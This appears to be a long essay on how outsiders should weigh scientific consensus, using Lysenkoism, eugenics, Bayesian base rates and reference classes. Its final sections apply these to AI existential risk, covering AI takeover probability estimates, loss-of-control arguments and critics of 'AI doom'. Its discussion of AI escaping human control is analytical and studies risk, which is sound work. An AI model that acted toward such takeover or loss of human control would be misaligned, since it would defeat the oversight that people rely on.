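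In August 1948 Lysenko told a meeting of the academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Several geneticists recanted before the meeting ended. The government stopped the teaching of genetics, and some 3,000 biologists lost their jobs. Lysenko kept much of his power under Nikita Khrushchev and lost it after Khrushchev fell in 1964.

Miller reports that the philosopher Aviezer Tucker uses Lysenko's theory to show why agreement can be a sign of knowledge only if it is uncoerced. Soviet scientists who did not support the theory risked being sent to the Gulag. The theory also spread to other communist countries, but few biologists adopted it where they could safely refuse. Wheat differed little between countries, so an outsider in 1950 could have seen that acceptance depended on which government a biologist lived under.

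A government that can force biologists to deny that genes exist could also force them to say the opposite, so forced agreement is in principle no evidence for or against an idea. In practice it probably counts against the idea, because governments seldom need to threaten scientists into believing what the evidence already shows.

### Judging a consensus from outside

Miller thinks we should trust a consensus when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it. The main alternative explanations are luck, a shared bias or misleading evidence, and a decision to present a united front. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists signed a report on atomic radiation that hid serious disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

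To rule out these alternatives, Miller asks whether the scientists share standards of evidence, whether varied lines of evidence seem to agree, and whether the group is socially diverse. Plate tectonics does well on all three. Eugenics shows that diversity isn't enough, since it attracted conservatives, socialists, doctors and budget-conscious legislators, each for their own reasons. The philosopher Miriam Solomon argues that different biases sometimes lead people to the same conclusion. Tucker rejects this as unlikely in a large and varied group, because different biases should lead to different conclusions, but eugenics seems to support Solomon. Eugenics fails Miller's test mainly because so much of its evidence came from one flawed source.

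His conditions are still fallible. The acid theory of ulcers would probably have passed in 1975.

*What is future-proof science?* (Vickers, 2022) proposes a simpler rule, that a claim is secure if at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community would call it a fact. Vickers says that no such claim has ever been overturned. This is hard to check because hardly anyone surveyed scientists in the past, so the person checking has to guess whether 95% believed a claim, already knowing how it turned out. From the 1920s until 1956, for instance, textbooks said that human cells have 48 chromosomes, when the correct number is 46. Vickers could reply that few specialists had ever counted them, but it would be more convincing to decide what counts as a large community before looking at the cases.

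He wants to set up an institute to survey scientists directly. Coda Story reports that plenty of people answered a trial question about the colour of grass, but it led to a philosophical argument and the data were nearly worthless. Even with better questions, a 95% threshold would not help much with ideas that have only recently stopped being fringe, because few of them have close to that much support.

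Citation patterns can show whether scientists agree without surveying them. Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, looked for groups of papers that mostly cite one another. If a literature has two equal camps and papers cite at random, half the citations should stay within a camp. If 90% do, the literature is sharply divided. They found that such divisions matter less as consensus forms, for example on the conclusions that smoking causes cancer and coffee does not.

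Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, object that the method treats hostile citations like friendly ones, and that the groups it finds may be specialities rather than opposing sides. Shwed and Bearman answer in *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012) that sorting citations into friendly and hostile would require expert judgment, which they were trying to avoid. The critics' point about specialities seems stronger, since two groups can fail to cite each other without disagreeing.

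Whoever is right, the method can detect that an argument has ended but not whether the right side won. It found consensus in research on the children of same-sex couples, but adams and Light (2015) warn in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* that a settled question has not necessarily been answered correctly. It would be useful to apply the method to literatures that settled on a mistake, such as research on ulcers before 1980, and see whether they look any different from those that settled on the right answer.

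### The cases by route

The table classifies the main cases by how they gained support and whether they passed a check by sceptics or outsiders before they were widely accepted. It includes some false ideas that convinced only one country or mainly the public, for comparison.

| Idea | Main routes | Passed an outside check? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulcer bacterium | Experiment | Yes | True |
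| Scabland flood | Independent lines of evidence, new generation | Yes | True |
| Continental drift | Instruments, prediction, independent lines of evidence | Yes | True |
| Doctors' hands spread childbed fever | Instruments, new generation | Yes | True |
| Birds' magnetic sense | Experiment | Yes | True |
| CFCs destroy ozone | Prediction, instruments, media | Yes | True |
| Eugenics | Foundations, state backing, political usefulness | No | Main factual claims false |
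| Lobotomy | Usefulness to crowded hospitals | No | False |
| Lysenkoism | State force, political usefulness | No | False |
| Polywater | Instruments, state money, media | Yes, at first | False |
| N-rays | Apparent experiments, national pride | No | False |
| Cold fusion | Media | No | False |
| Ehrlich's famines | Media | No | False |

All six true ideas passed an outside check, but only one of the seven false ones did. True ideas were therefore seven times as likely to pass in this sample, but there are two good reasons not to take that ratio at face value.

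One problem is hindsight. We now describe the N-ray experiments as "apparent" because we know that Wood removed the prism and nobody noticed. But a sympathetic reader could have pointed to dozens of confirming papers in 1904, and to Texas A&M and Georgia Tech in support of cold fusion in April 1989. Family studies by several investigators seemed to confirm eugenics, and surgeons in more than one country reported success with lobotomy. If we code these four ideas as passing, five of the seven false ideas pass, and the ratio falls from 7 to 1.4.

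Confirmation by people who expected an idea to fail is more telling than confirmation by its supporters, and an onlooker can often distinguish the two at the time. A careful reader in 1904 would have noticed that physicists in Germany and Britain who looked for N-rays saw nothing, and doctors attacked Moniz's lobotomy results at once. The distinction isn't foolproof, as the polywater case shows.

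The other problem is that famous cases are unrepresentative. Most histories, like the viral list of mavericks examined in *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, favour scientists with a dramatic story. People are more likely to remember true ideas that were vindicated by a clever experiment and false ones that ruined lives or wasted a fortune. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of accepted true ideas and 30% of accepted false ones passed an outside check, a ratio of 2. Suppose also that historians remember 30% of the true ideas that passed and 10% of those that didn't, but only 5% of the false ideas that passed and 20% of those that didn't. Among the remembered ideas, 82% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones will have passed, a ratio of more than 8. The table could therefore easily look as it does even if passing an outside check were only a modest sign of truth.

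### What a blind coding would need

A fair test, like a direct count, would need a sample of ideas chosen without regard to outcome. Before reading about the ideas, the researchers would publish their definitions of each route, including how many laboratories must reproduce a result for it to count as replicated and who counts as a sceptic. They would also need a rule for ideas that took several routes, as most of those in the table did.

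The coders would read only documents written before a fixed date, such as the year a standard textbook first presented the idea as accepted. Other people, who had not seen the codes, would judge whether the idea is true. At least two coders would classify each case separately, to test whether the categories are clear. If the coders often disagreed about the route, the categories would be too vague to use.

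Keeping the coders blind to whether each claim proved correct would be the hardest part. Anyone qualified to read a geology paper from 1930 knows that continents move, so removing the names would not blind them. The researchers would probably have to use claims too obscure for the coders to know the outcome, which would also reduce the problem of fame. The results might then apply better to ordinary claims than to scientific revolutions.

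They would also need more cases. If the true rates were 60% and 30%, a study would need about 42 true ideas and 42 false ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

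## How much acceptance should change belief

Nobody has carried out a blind coding of this kind, so an onlooker has to judge newly accepted ideas without one. Bayes' rule gives the right amount to update if the onlooker can supply three numbers: how probable the idea was beforehand, how often specialists come to accept true fringe ideas, and how often they come to accept false ones. The rule is simplest with odds, so that a 2% chance becomes odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49:

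odds after acceptance = odds before × (chance of acceptance if true ÷ chance of acceptance if false)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio.

### A thousand fringe ideas

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 fringe ideas are true, and that specialists eventually accept 30% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. They then accept 6 true ideas and about 10 false ones, so about 38% of the accepted ideas are true. Bayes' rule gives the same result, because a likelihood ratio of 30 raises the odds that an idea is true from 1:49 to 30:49, or 30 chances in 79.

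If specialists instead accept 5% of the false ideas, they accept 49 false ideas and 6 true ones, and the share of accepted ideas that are true falls to about 11%. If 100 of the 1,000 ideas are true and the original acceptance rates apply, specialists accept 30 true ideas and 9 false ones, and the share rises to about 77%.

| True ideas among the 1,000 | Share of accepted ideas that are true, if 1% of false ideas gain acceptance | The same, if 5% do |
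|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 38% | 11% |
| 100 | 77% | 40% |

In this table, acceptance makes an idea 4 to 29 times as probable, but raises its probability above 50% in only one of the six cases.

How often specialists accept false ideas usually matters more than how often they miss true ones. If they accepted all 20 true ideas in the first example, only two-thirds of the accepted ideas would be true. If they still accepted only 30% of the true ideas but accepted just 1 in 1,000 of the false ones, about 86% of the accepted ideas would be true.

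Continued rejection changes the probability that an idea is true much less than acceptance does. In the first example, specialists never accept about 984 of the ideas, and 14 of those are true, so the probability for an idea that stays on the fringe falls from 2% to about 1.4%. Contrarians are right that rejection proves very little, but that doesn't make an improbable idea likely.

### The base-rate fallacy

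Philosophers of science have argued for a quarter of a century about a similar calculation, in which the evidence for a theory is its success at prediction. Scientific realists infer a theory's truth from its success (the no-miracles argument), and their opponents answer with the pessimistic induction. In *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, Magnus and Callender (2004) argue that both sides commit the base rate fallacy. Colin Howson had already made this charge against the realists, and Peter Lewis had made it against the pessimists.

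The chance that a positive test result is correct depends on how common the condition is. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 51 will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. A patient who tests positive therefore has about a 2% chance of having the disease, though many people, including doctors, would guess near 95%.

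Realists treat a theory's success as evidence that it is true. In one of Magnus and Callender's illustrations, a theory has a 90% chance of being successful, a 95% chance if it is true, and a 5% chance if it is false. A successful theory is then 99.7% likely to be true. But these three numbers imply that about 94% of all theories, successful or not, are true, which is roughly what the realist was trying to prove. Pessimists have the opposite problem because, as Lewis pointed out, Laudan's ratio may mean only that true theories used to be rare.

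The two sides therefore talk past each other. Realists ask for stricter kinds of success, and their opponents look for more false theories that succeeded, but neither gives the base rate. Magnus and Callender doubt that anyone could find it, since nobody can list all the theories scientists have considered. Counting only the theories that mature sciences now endorse would not help, because scientists chose those theories partly for their success.

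They suggest replacing "wholesale" arguments about science in general with "retail" arguments, which look at the evidence for each claim. When physicists were looking for the W particle, for example, other events could have mimicked it. But the physicists could use well-tested theories of other particles to predict how often such events would occur, so they had a false positive rate they could trust.

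Defenders of the realist argument have made several replies, some of them rather weak. A 2022 conference abstract, *The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy*, points out that people can't neglect a base rate they don't have access to. That may clear realists of neglect, but they still need the base rate to reach their conclusion. *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) says that realists are defending only well-established theories, not current theories in general. This reply is better, because a theory that has passed many hard tests can overcome a very low prior, but it doesn't apply to an idea that specialists accepted only last year.

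The philosopher Stathis Psillos argued that it is sometimes reasonable to ignore base rates, and used a well-known puzzle about a taxi. In a city where 85% of the taxis are green and 15% are blue, a witness to an accident at night says the taxi was blue. Tests show that she identifies the colour correctly 80% of the time. Most people conclude that the taxi was 80% likely to be blue, but the right answer is:

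(0.15 × 0.80) ÷ (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) ≈ 41%

Psillos suggested that a witness who knows most taxis are green will say "blue" only when she is sure, and that scientists, who know most theories fail, are similarly cautious. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, answers that caution only lowers the false positive rate. If 1 theory in 1,000 is true and only 1% of false theories succeed, a successful theory still has a 9% chance of being true. Howson (2013), in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, also rejected an attempt to rescue the argument and saw no realistic hope for it.

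Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, objects that the charge of base rate fallacy assumes theories are drawn at random, whereas scientists select them. Her critics accept that scientists may favour true theories but say this doesn't show how many of the selected theories are true.

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann offer the most promising reply, which uses the success rate of a whole field. Suppose that 20 of every 100 theories tested in a field succeed, and that at most 5% of false theories would. Then at most 5 of the 20 successful theories are false, so at least 15 are true. The base rate of true theories must therefore be at least 15%, which follows from the success rate and the false positive rate without assuming a base rate in advance.

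In *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory*, Nyström (2025) defends this method against two objections by Florian Boge. Boge asks why the record of older theories should tell us anything about a new one, since nobody would have trusted an untried weather forecaster in ancient Greece just because some others had done fairly well. Nyström replies that the field's record gives a sensible estimate until someone offers a specific reason to think the new theory is different.

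Boge also points out that theories in a field may contradict one another. If they fell into 20 equally large groups, each incompatible with the others, at most 5% could be true, and the 15% in the example would be impossible. Nyström accepts the arithmetic but attributes the impossible result to the assumption that false theories rarely succeed. He seems right, but then the whole method depends on that assumption, which Laudan's examples were meant to undermine.

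The same reasoning works for fringe ideas. If specialists accept 50 of every 1,000, and at most 10 of those can be false, at least 40 are true. But if they accept only 16, as in the first example above, the guaranteed number of true ideas falls to 6. This argument requires knowing how often specialists accept false ideas.

### What the historical record can supply

The historical record is clearest about which false ideas specialists accepted, because cases such as eugenics, lobotomy and polywater are well documented. Estimating how often false ideas gain acceptance would also require a count of the ones that never caught on, and nobody kept a list of those.

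The data on how often true ideas are accepted have a different gap, because historians can count the true ideas that specialists eventually accepted but not the ones they still reject. But historians can measure how long the accepted ideas waited. If half of them waited more than 30 years, specialists accept at most half of all true fringe ideas within 30 years, however many true ideas are still rejected.

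A direct count of once-fringe ideas would make these inputs unnecessary, but nobody has made one. Dyck warns that gaps in historical records are certainly not random, so estimates based on those records will be biased by an unknown amount.

It is also unclear which failed ideas to include. Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, raises this problem against Lewis, whose defence of realism needs a large number of theories that were both false and unsuccessful. Saatsi asks whether to count only proposals by eminent scientists or everything scientists published in journals. Including more hopeless theories makes success look like a more reliable test of truth, since almost none of them succeeded.

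The choice of which ideas to list doesn't distort this calculation as long as every number comes from the same list. Suppose no specialist would have accepted 800 of the 980 false ideas in the first example. Removing them leaves 200 ideas, of which 20, or 10%, are true. The 10 or so false ideas that gained acceptance now come from a group of 180, so the false acceptance rate rises from 1% to more than 5%, and the chance that an accepted idea is true remains 38%.

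Anyone who combines the 10% prior from the shorter list with the 1% error rate from the longer one will get 77%, twice the correct figure. Someone could easily make this mistake by basing the prior on claims by trained researchers, then judging how well specialists resist false ideas from how few of them believe in an expanding Earth.

### The reference class problem

Even with perfect records, someone judging a new idea would have to decide which past ideas it resembles. In 1927 a geologist could have grouped Bretz's flood with claims that experienced field geologists had published in good journals, many of them true, or with stories about giant floods, nearly all of them false.

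We can classify a claim in several ways, and its probability may change with the classification. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that this problem affects many accounts of probability, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, and not just those that define probability as a frequency, as people usually think. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) likewise argues that calling a probability a degree of belief doesn't establish which facts should determine it.

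The reference class problem is less serious for people who make many predictions at once. An insurer can group drivers by age, by car or by address, and see which grouping predicts accidents best. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* concludes that purely statistical tools can keep the problem small there but can't solve it for an individual case.

Users of LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, argued about this in January 2010. A contributor called taw posted *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, which recommended the "outside view", or ignoring the details of a case and predicting from what happened in similar ones. Many people on the site expected a "singularity", in which superhuman AI would transform the world. taw classed this with all "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", put the success rate of such beliefs at zero, and gave the singularity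 a very low probability. taw also invited readers to suggest a class in which the singularity would look likely.

Readers proposed several rival classes. taw had also dismissed cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, because everything else that promised eternal life had failed. One reader instead grouped cryonics with techniques for reversing what people once considered irreversible death, such as heart transplants and CPR. The reader conceded that these examples all concerned the heart, which is basically a pump, whereas cryonics has to preserve a brain.

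Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder and a prominent writer on AI risk, assigned taw's scepticism to the class of "beliefs the future will be just like the past", which he also gave a success rate of zero. He was mocking the method, which he called "reference class tennis". He agreed that the outside view works for predicting how long Christmas shopping will take, because the new case resembles the past ones as closely as they resemble each other. But for events 20 years away, he thought choosing one class out of a hundred amounted to assuming the conclusion. He wrote that the outside view, used that way, was "more of a conversation-halter than a proven mode of thinking".

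Flying machines illustrate Yudkowsky's point well. In 1900 nobody had built a working aeroplane or a perpetual motion machine. But physicists had good reasons to think perpetual motion impossible, and anyone could see that birds fly. Someone who looked only at the two track records would have given both machines the same chance.

taw replied that the outside view should still be the default, because nobody has shown that reasoning from the details is free of systematic bias. This is a fair point. Ehrlich had plenty of details about wheat harvests and birth rates, and was badly wrong about famine. Another reader noted that during each scare about coal, food or oil, somebody who ignored the details and predicted the usual economic growth of 2 or 3% a year would have been right. Yudkowsky thought these were good examples but suspected that the reader had picked them for their outcomes.

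A record of zero also doesn't justify a probability of zero. One traditional estimate, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success next time is:

1 ÷ (n + 2)

This gives about 1% after 100 failed predictions of a new world, and about 0.1% after 1,000. Even if taw chose the right class, the starting estimate depends on how many prophecies one counts, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 would raise an estimate of 1% to about 50%. Yudkowsky was therefore right that the record could not end the discussion, since it can only show how strong the other evidence needs to be.

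### Remedies and their limits

taw had described the difficulty in an earlier post, *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*. If climate science belongs with mainstream science, it is very probably right. If it belongs with highly politicised science, taw thought it far more likely to be wrong, and if it belongs with scientific predictions of doom, almost certain to be. (Many of taw's examples of failed science are themselves disputed.)

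The most obvious remedy is to agree on the reference class before looking at its record. taw thought this reasonable for forecasting the cost of public projects. Planners have many old projects to compare, and it would be hard for them to dispute that a new railway belongs with earlier railways. But the remedy works less well when the records are already well known. Someone who knows that most doomsday predictions failed can choose that class in advance and still know what the result will be.

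Averaging several classes avoids relying on just one, but the result depends on how finely one divides them. Suppose three classes imply probabilities of 60%, 10% and 1% for a claim, which average about 24%. If somebody splits the last class into religious and secular prophecies, each with a 1% success rate, the average falls to 18% without any new evidence.

A reader of the earlier post suggested using the overlap between the classes. This is often good advice. For example, the record of bears is a better guide to how dangerous a bear is than the record of all land mammals, most of which are harmless. For unusual claims, though, the overlap may contain hardly any cases. Very few warnings of catastrophe from a new technology have been rejected by specialists, later accepted by them, and then tested.

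taw sometimes used different classes for different parts of a claim, treating the predicted change in the climate as politicised science and the predicted harm to people as doomsday prophecy. Dividing the claim is sensible, for the same reason that Wegener's theory needed separate scores for its parts. But each part still needs a class, and people who disagree about the whole may disagree about those as well.

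Another reader suggests compiling a history of past disputes, coding which reference classes each belonged to, and checking which classes predicted who was right. This would be the best remedy because it would replace arguments about similarity with evidence. Until someone does it, it is probably best to try several plausible classes and report the range of results. If the conclusion changes completely with the class, the base rate provides little support for it.

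### Counting the same evidence twice

One can also update on each class in turn, but a reader of taw's earlier post warned that one must then allow for overlap between the classes. Ehrlich's predicted famines, for example, could count twice against a new warning, as a failed prediction of doom and as politicised science.

The same mistake can happen with acceptance. Suppose someone gives the bacterial theory of ulcers a 2% chance, then reads the Austrian trial in which antibiotics stopped most ulcers from returning. If that result is 100 times as probable when the theory is true, the odds rise from 1 to 49 to 100 to 49, or 67%. A year later the reader learns that specialists have accepted the theory. Multiplying by the earlier likelihood ratio of 30 would raise the probability to 98%. But the specialists changed their minds largely because of trials like that one, so the reader would be counting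 it twice. The correct formula is:

final odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the evidence × likelihood ratio of acceptance, given that evidence

If specialists would accept a true theory 90% of the time after such a trial and a false one 45% of the time, the last ratio is 2 instead of 30. The reader should then end up about 80% confident that the theory is true.

Acceptance by specialists usually tells even a reader who has seen the trials something more, because specialists may know about other trials or may have looked for flaws that the reader would miss. A reader who had already studied all the evidence presented at the 1994 conference on ulcers, and could judge it as well as the panel, should hardly have changed their belief after the panel's verdict. Someone who can't judge the evidence should give acceptance its full weight. A 16-year-old, for example, can't count the protons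 in a gold atom and has to trust the textbook that says there are 79.

Later endorsements, such as textbooks, prizes and government reports, often follow from the specialists' decision, and when they do, they add little further evidence. For example, Marshall and Warren's 2005 Nobel Prize added hardly any for someone who already knew that gastroenterologists accepted their theory.

People can also count a reason for doubt twice. If the witness to the taxi accident reports only how the taxi looked to her, a listener should allow for most taxis being green. But if she has already allowed for that and still concludes that the taxi was probably blue, she must have seen it clearly enough to outweigh odds of 85 to 15, and the listener should not apply those odds again.

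Specialists' probabilities work the same way. A specialist who gives a strange idea a 10% chance has normally already allowed for the fact that most strange ideas are wrong. An onlooker who cuts the figure to 1% for that reason counts the doubt twice, unless there is reason to think the specialist's prior was too high. That could easily happen in a field that mainly attracts people who already believe in its subject.

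## What the record implies for AI existential risk

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years above 10%. Hubinger presumably knows that most predictions of doom fail, so anyone who lowers this estimate for that reason alone may be counting the same doubt twice. But Hubinger could still have started from too high a prior, which the record of earlier ideas can partly check.

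### From the visionary fringe to the Senate

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine much cleverer than people could design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". Few scientists took this up, and the astronomer Martin Rees later placed two leading believers in it at or beyond "the visionary fringe" (Burden et al., 2023, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute to build safe superhuman AI in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded an institute at Oxford in 2005. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) reached a wide audience, though *Diary of a Doomer* recalls that AI researchers often dismissed it as "philosophy". In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Brookings, *Are AI existential risks real and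 what should we do about them*), and a speech to the European Parliament echoed it (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026, *AI going rogue?*). In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that drew over 100 million views, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

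In those years, specialists and governments accepted only that the risk deserves attention. The 2023 statement gives no probability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose advisers included nominees from more than 30 countries, treats loss of control as one of several emerging risks and recommends no policy. Even a 15% chance of extinction would leave survival far more likely. The public seems to go further. In October 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% answered somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). But "somewhat likely" can cover a wide range of probabilities, and probably few of the respondents had studied the question.

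### Alexander's ten years

In his 2017 essay *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, Scott Alexander says he once believed that he and his friends were right about AI risk and the experts were wrong. Then, at a conference in Asilomar, California, he heard people from MIT and Harvard say how worried they were. Bostrom had begun writing extensively on the subject in the early 2000s, so Alexander estimates that the field took only about ten years to mostly accept a theory that sounded insane. He considers this a strong argument that scientists are not closed-minded.

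It would be circular to argue that the danger from AI is real because scientists judge strange ideas well and have accepted this one. The AI case counts as a success for scientific judgment only if the danger is real, which is in dispute. Alexander raises a version of this problem when he asks whether science really keeps agreeing with the truth or whether his idea of science merely keeps agreeing with his idea of the truth. He also claimed only that there was no consensus against the theory. Quick acceptance by itself proves little, since Western chemists took up polywater, which does not exist, within about three years of hearing of it.

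Cases of individual experts changing their minds are better evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that made modern AI possible, used to think that general AI was decades away. He shortened his estimate as the systems improved, and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. His change of mind resembles that of the cancer researcher who set out to refute Marshall and ended up agreeing with him, except that the researcher had experiments on ulcers and infection to go on and Hinton had nothing comparable on extinction.

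### Famines and other scares

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, whose predicted famines never came. Both told the public that disaster was nearly certain and that nobody was ready for it. Ehrlich later maintained that he had only got the dates wrong, and Pessimists Archive asks by what date Yudkowsky would admit a mistake. The question is fair, because Yudkowsky avoids giving dates. No number of years without disaster can refute him, so he should get little credit for not having been refuted yet.

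The rest of the comparison is weaker, because Ehrlich was wrong about harvests and birth rates, which have no bearing on AI. A case against Yudkowsky would have to identify something that will keep machines harmless. The article suggests that intelligence may bring diminishing returns, and that chess, where computers have long beaten people, is a misleading example because a program can practise it millions of times in a closed world. A reader replied in the comments that this explains why computers mastered chess first, but not why messier tasks should be out of reach. Events since then have supported the reply more than the article, which also doubted that a superhuman system was anywhere close.

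In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. His list includes the population bomb, peak oil and the zombie apocalypse, though no expert ever forecast the last of these. He leaves out nuclear war because he thinks that danger was real, but with it the list would no longer contain only errors. He also counts as a failure a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, because Covid-19 killed 7 million. That warning fits poorly on a list of false alarms, since a terrible pandemic started a year later. His figure is also roughly the number of reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone, including deaths that nobody attributed to the virus.

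Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026) gives a more careful account, describing a recurring cycle. In his account, intellectuals point out, correctly, that some technology could destroy civilisation if taken to an extreme. Some of them then vividly describe this happening within a decade or two, based on much looser assumptions. Activists and novelists drop the caveats, and after twenty or thirty years the public loses interest. Between the world wars, for example, the British politician Stanley Baldwin said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attack. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europeans, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century.

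Landau-Taylor thinks that each scare goes wrong in the leap from "possible" to "soon", and that audiences want stories of doom whether or not the argument holds. If he is right, the popularity of such a story is poor evidence for it, though not evidence against it either. He says himself that each prediction needs to be judged on its technical merits. A prediction of doom can also be partly right, as Wegener's theory was. Baldwin was right that bombers would devastate cities but wrong about the scale.

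### Who gains from the fear

Several critics think that AI companies benefit from talk of extinction. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says that the industry imposed the story and that journalists assume its engineers must know best. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, says that AI companies talk endlessly about harms that might come later, whereas tobacco executives decided at a 1953 meeting to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, says that the warnings work as advertising because they imply that a machine powerful enough to end civilisation can also handle everyday tasks such as answering email. But he accepts that the danger could be real.

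Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about the danger long before anyone sold chatbots, which is evidence against the theory that AI companies invented the fear. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, is impatient with the whole discussion, but grants that the worry is old and helped motivate many of the founders. The warnings also hurt the companies, which makes them less likely to be advertising. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that the company would not sell shares to the public that year because of safety concerns.

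Landau-Taylor says Yudkowsky's writing helped inspire Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to start their companies. If so, the companies did not invent the fear of AI, but their leaders' views are also less independent of Yudkowsky's. Their agreement that AI is dangerous then adds little to his own testimony, just as the geneticists who all relied on Goddard added little to Goddard's evidence. Hinton is a better witness because he changed his mind late, after decades of technical work.

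Other critics, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, trace the movements behind much of the concern back to eugenics. There is a real connection through Julian Huxley, who campaigned for sterilization and popularised "transhumanism", the hope that people will use technology to surpass human limits. Several early writers on superhuman AI were transhumanists. This history is a reason to examine the movements' values, such as whose future counts, but it has no bearing on whether people will be able to control advanced AI. Doctors still use Ronald Fisher's statistical methods to test drugs, although he was a eugenicist too.

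### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

Critics who list failed prophecies usually choose a reference class before they start. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* instead tries many, to get a starting estimate of the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI better than people at nearly everything, causes human extinction by 2070. The table gives his main classes and the fifty-year chance of extinction each implies.

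| Reference class | What he counted | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Other species that died out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Human extinctions so far (none) | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Defective products | Recalls of cars, drugs and meat | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Serious incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
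| Other proposed causes of extinction | Asteroids, supernovas, biological weapons | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

Each row depends heavily on judgment. About half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans reached them, so one could start from 50%. But other great apes are intelligent too, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions they caused. Dividing the 50% by the eight living species of great ape gives about 6%, and by the roughly 450 species of primate, 0.1%. The estimate varies 450-fold depending on which animals count as intelligent.

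For inventions, he starts as if there had already been half an extinction and half a survival. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimate for the next one is:

0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

This gives about 6% with seven such inventions and about 0.6% with eighty, which together span nearly his whole range for the class. The number of inventions depends on whether one counts broad categories or individual devices. The absence of extinctions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be alive to record one.

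Overall, he puts the starting estimate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. An ordinary mean of his fifty-year estimates gives nearly 4%, because a few high values dominate it. A geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates instead of adding them, gives 0.03% from much the same numbers. He gives the most weight to the comparison with species, followed by the other proposed causes of extinction, and invites readers to choose their own weights.

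Freitas-Groff thinks the exercise is useful even though a 1,700-fold range is too wide to be much of a forecast. He answers Yudkowsky's complaint about "reference class tennis" by arguing that listing the classes shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a given conclusion. In his list, a high estimate depends heavily on what humans did to other animals, and few of the classes support odds of doom above one half. He also estimated that AGI would come to control 5% to 60% of humanity's resources. If that is even roughly right, people are much more likely to lose a large part of their power to AI than to die out, and a permanent loss of control is also an existential risk.

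### Whether AI escapes every class

In 2026, people interested in AI risk disagreed about whether any such list can help. Defenders of the concern often answer a historical comparison by saying that AI is different in kind. Sceptics objected that this answer can be given to any comparison, because superintelligence does not exist yet and so belongs to no sample. They said defenders can also assume it is clever enough to overcome any obstacle a critic mentions, and that nothing observed in present systems can count against the concern. They added that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so nobody should trust a purely deductive argument about a machine that nobody has built.

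The defence of reasoning from concepts was that some questions can't be answered any other way. The histories of electricity and television are a good guide to how quickly people adopt AI, but they can't show whether AI will take over all intellectual work, because electricity, unlike AI, had no obvious way of doing so.

Both sides have a point. A claimed difference between AI and something it is compared to should count only if somebody says what it is and why it affects the outcome. For example, AI could try again after failing and an asteroid can't, which is a good reason to think that AI may be more dangerous. "Superintelligence could find a way" doesn't meet this standard, because it would apply equally well to any outcome. A defender also can't reject every comparison and then cite the fate of other animals, which is itself a comparison. The dispute would be easier to settle if both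 sides split AI risk into separate claims, because some of them concern systems that already exist.

### Four claims, two of them tested

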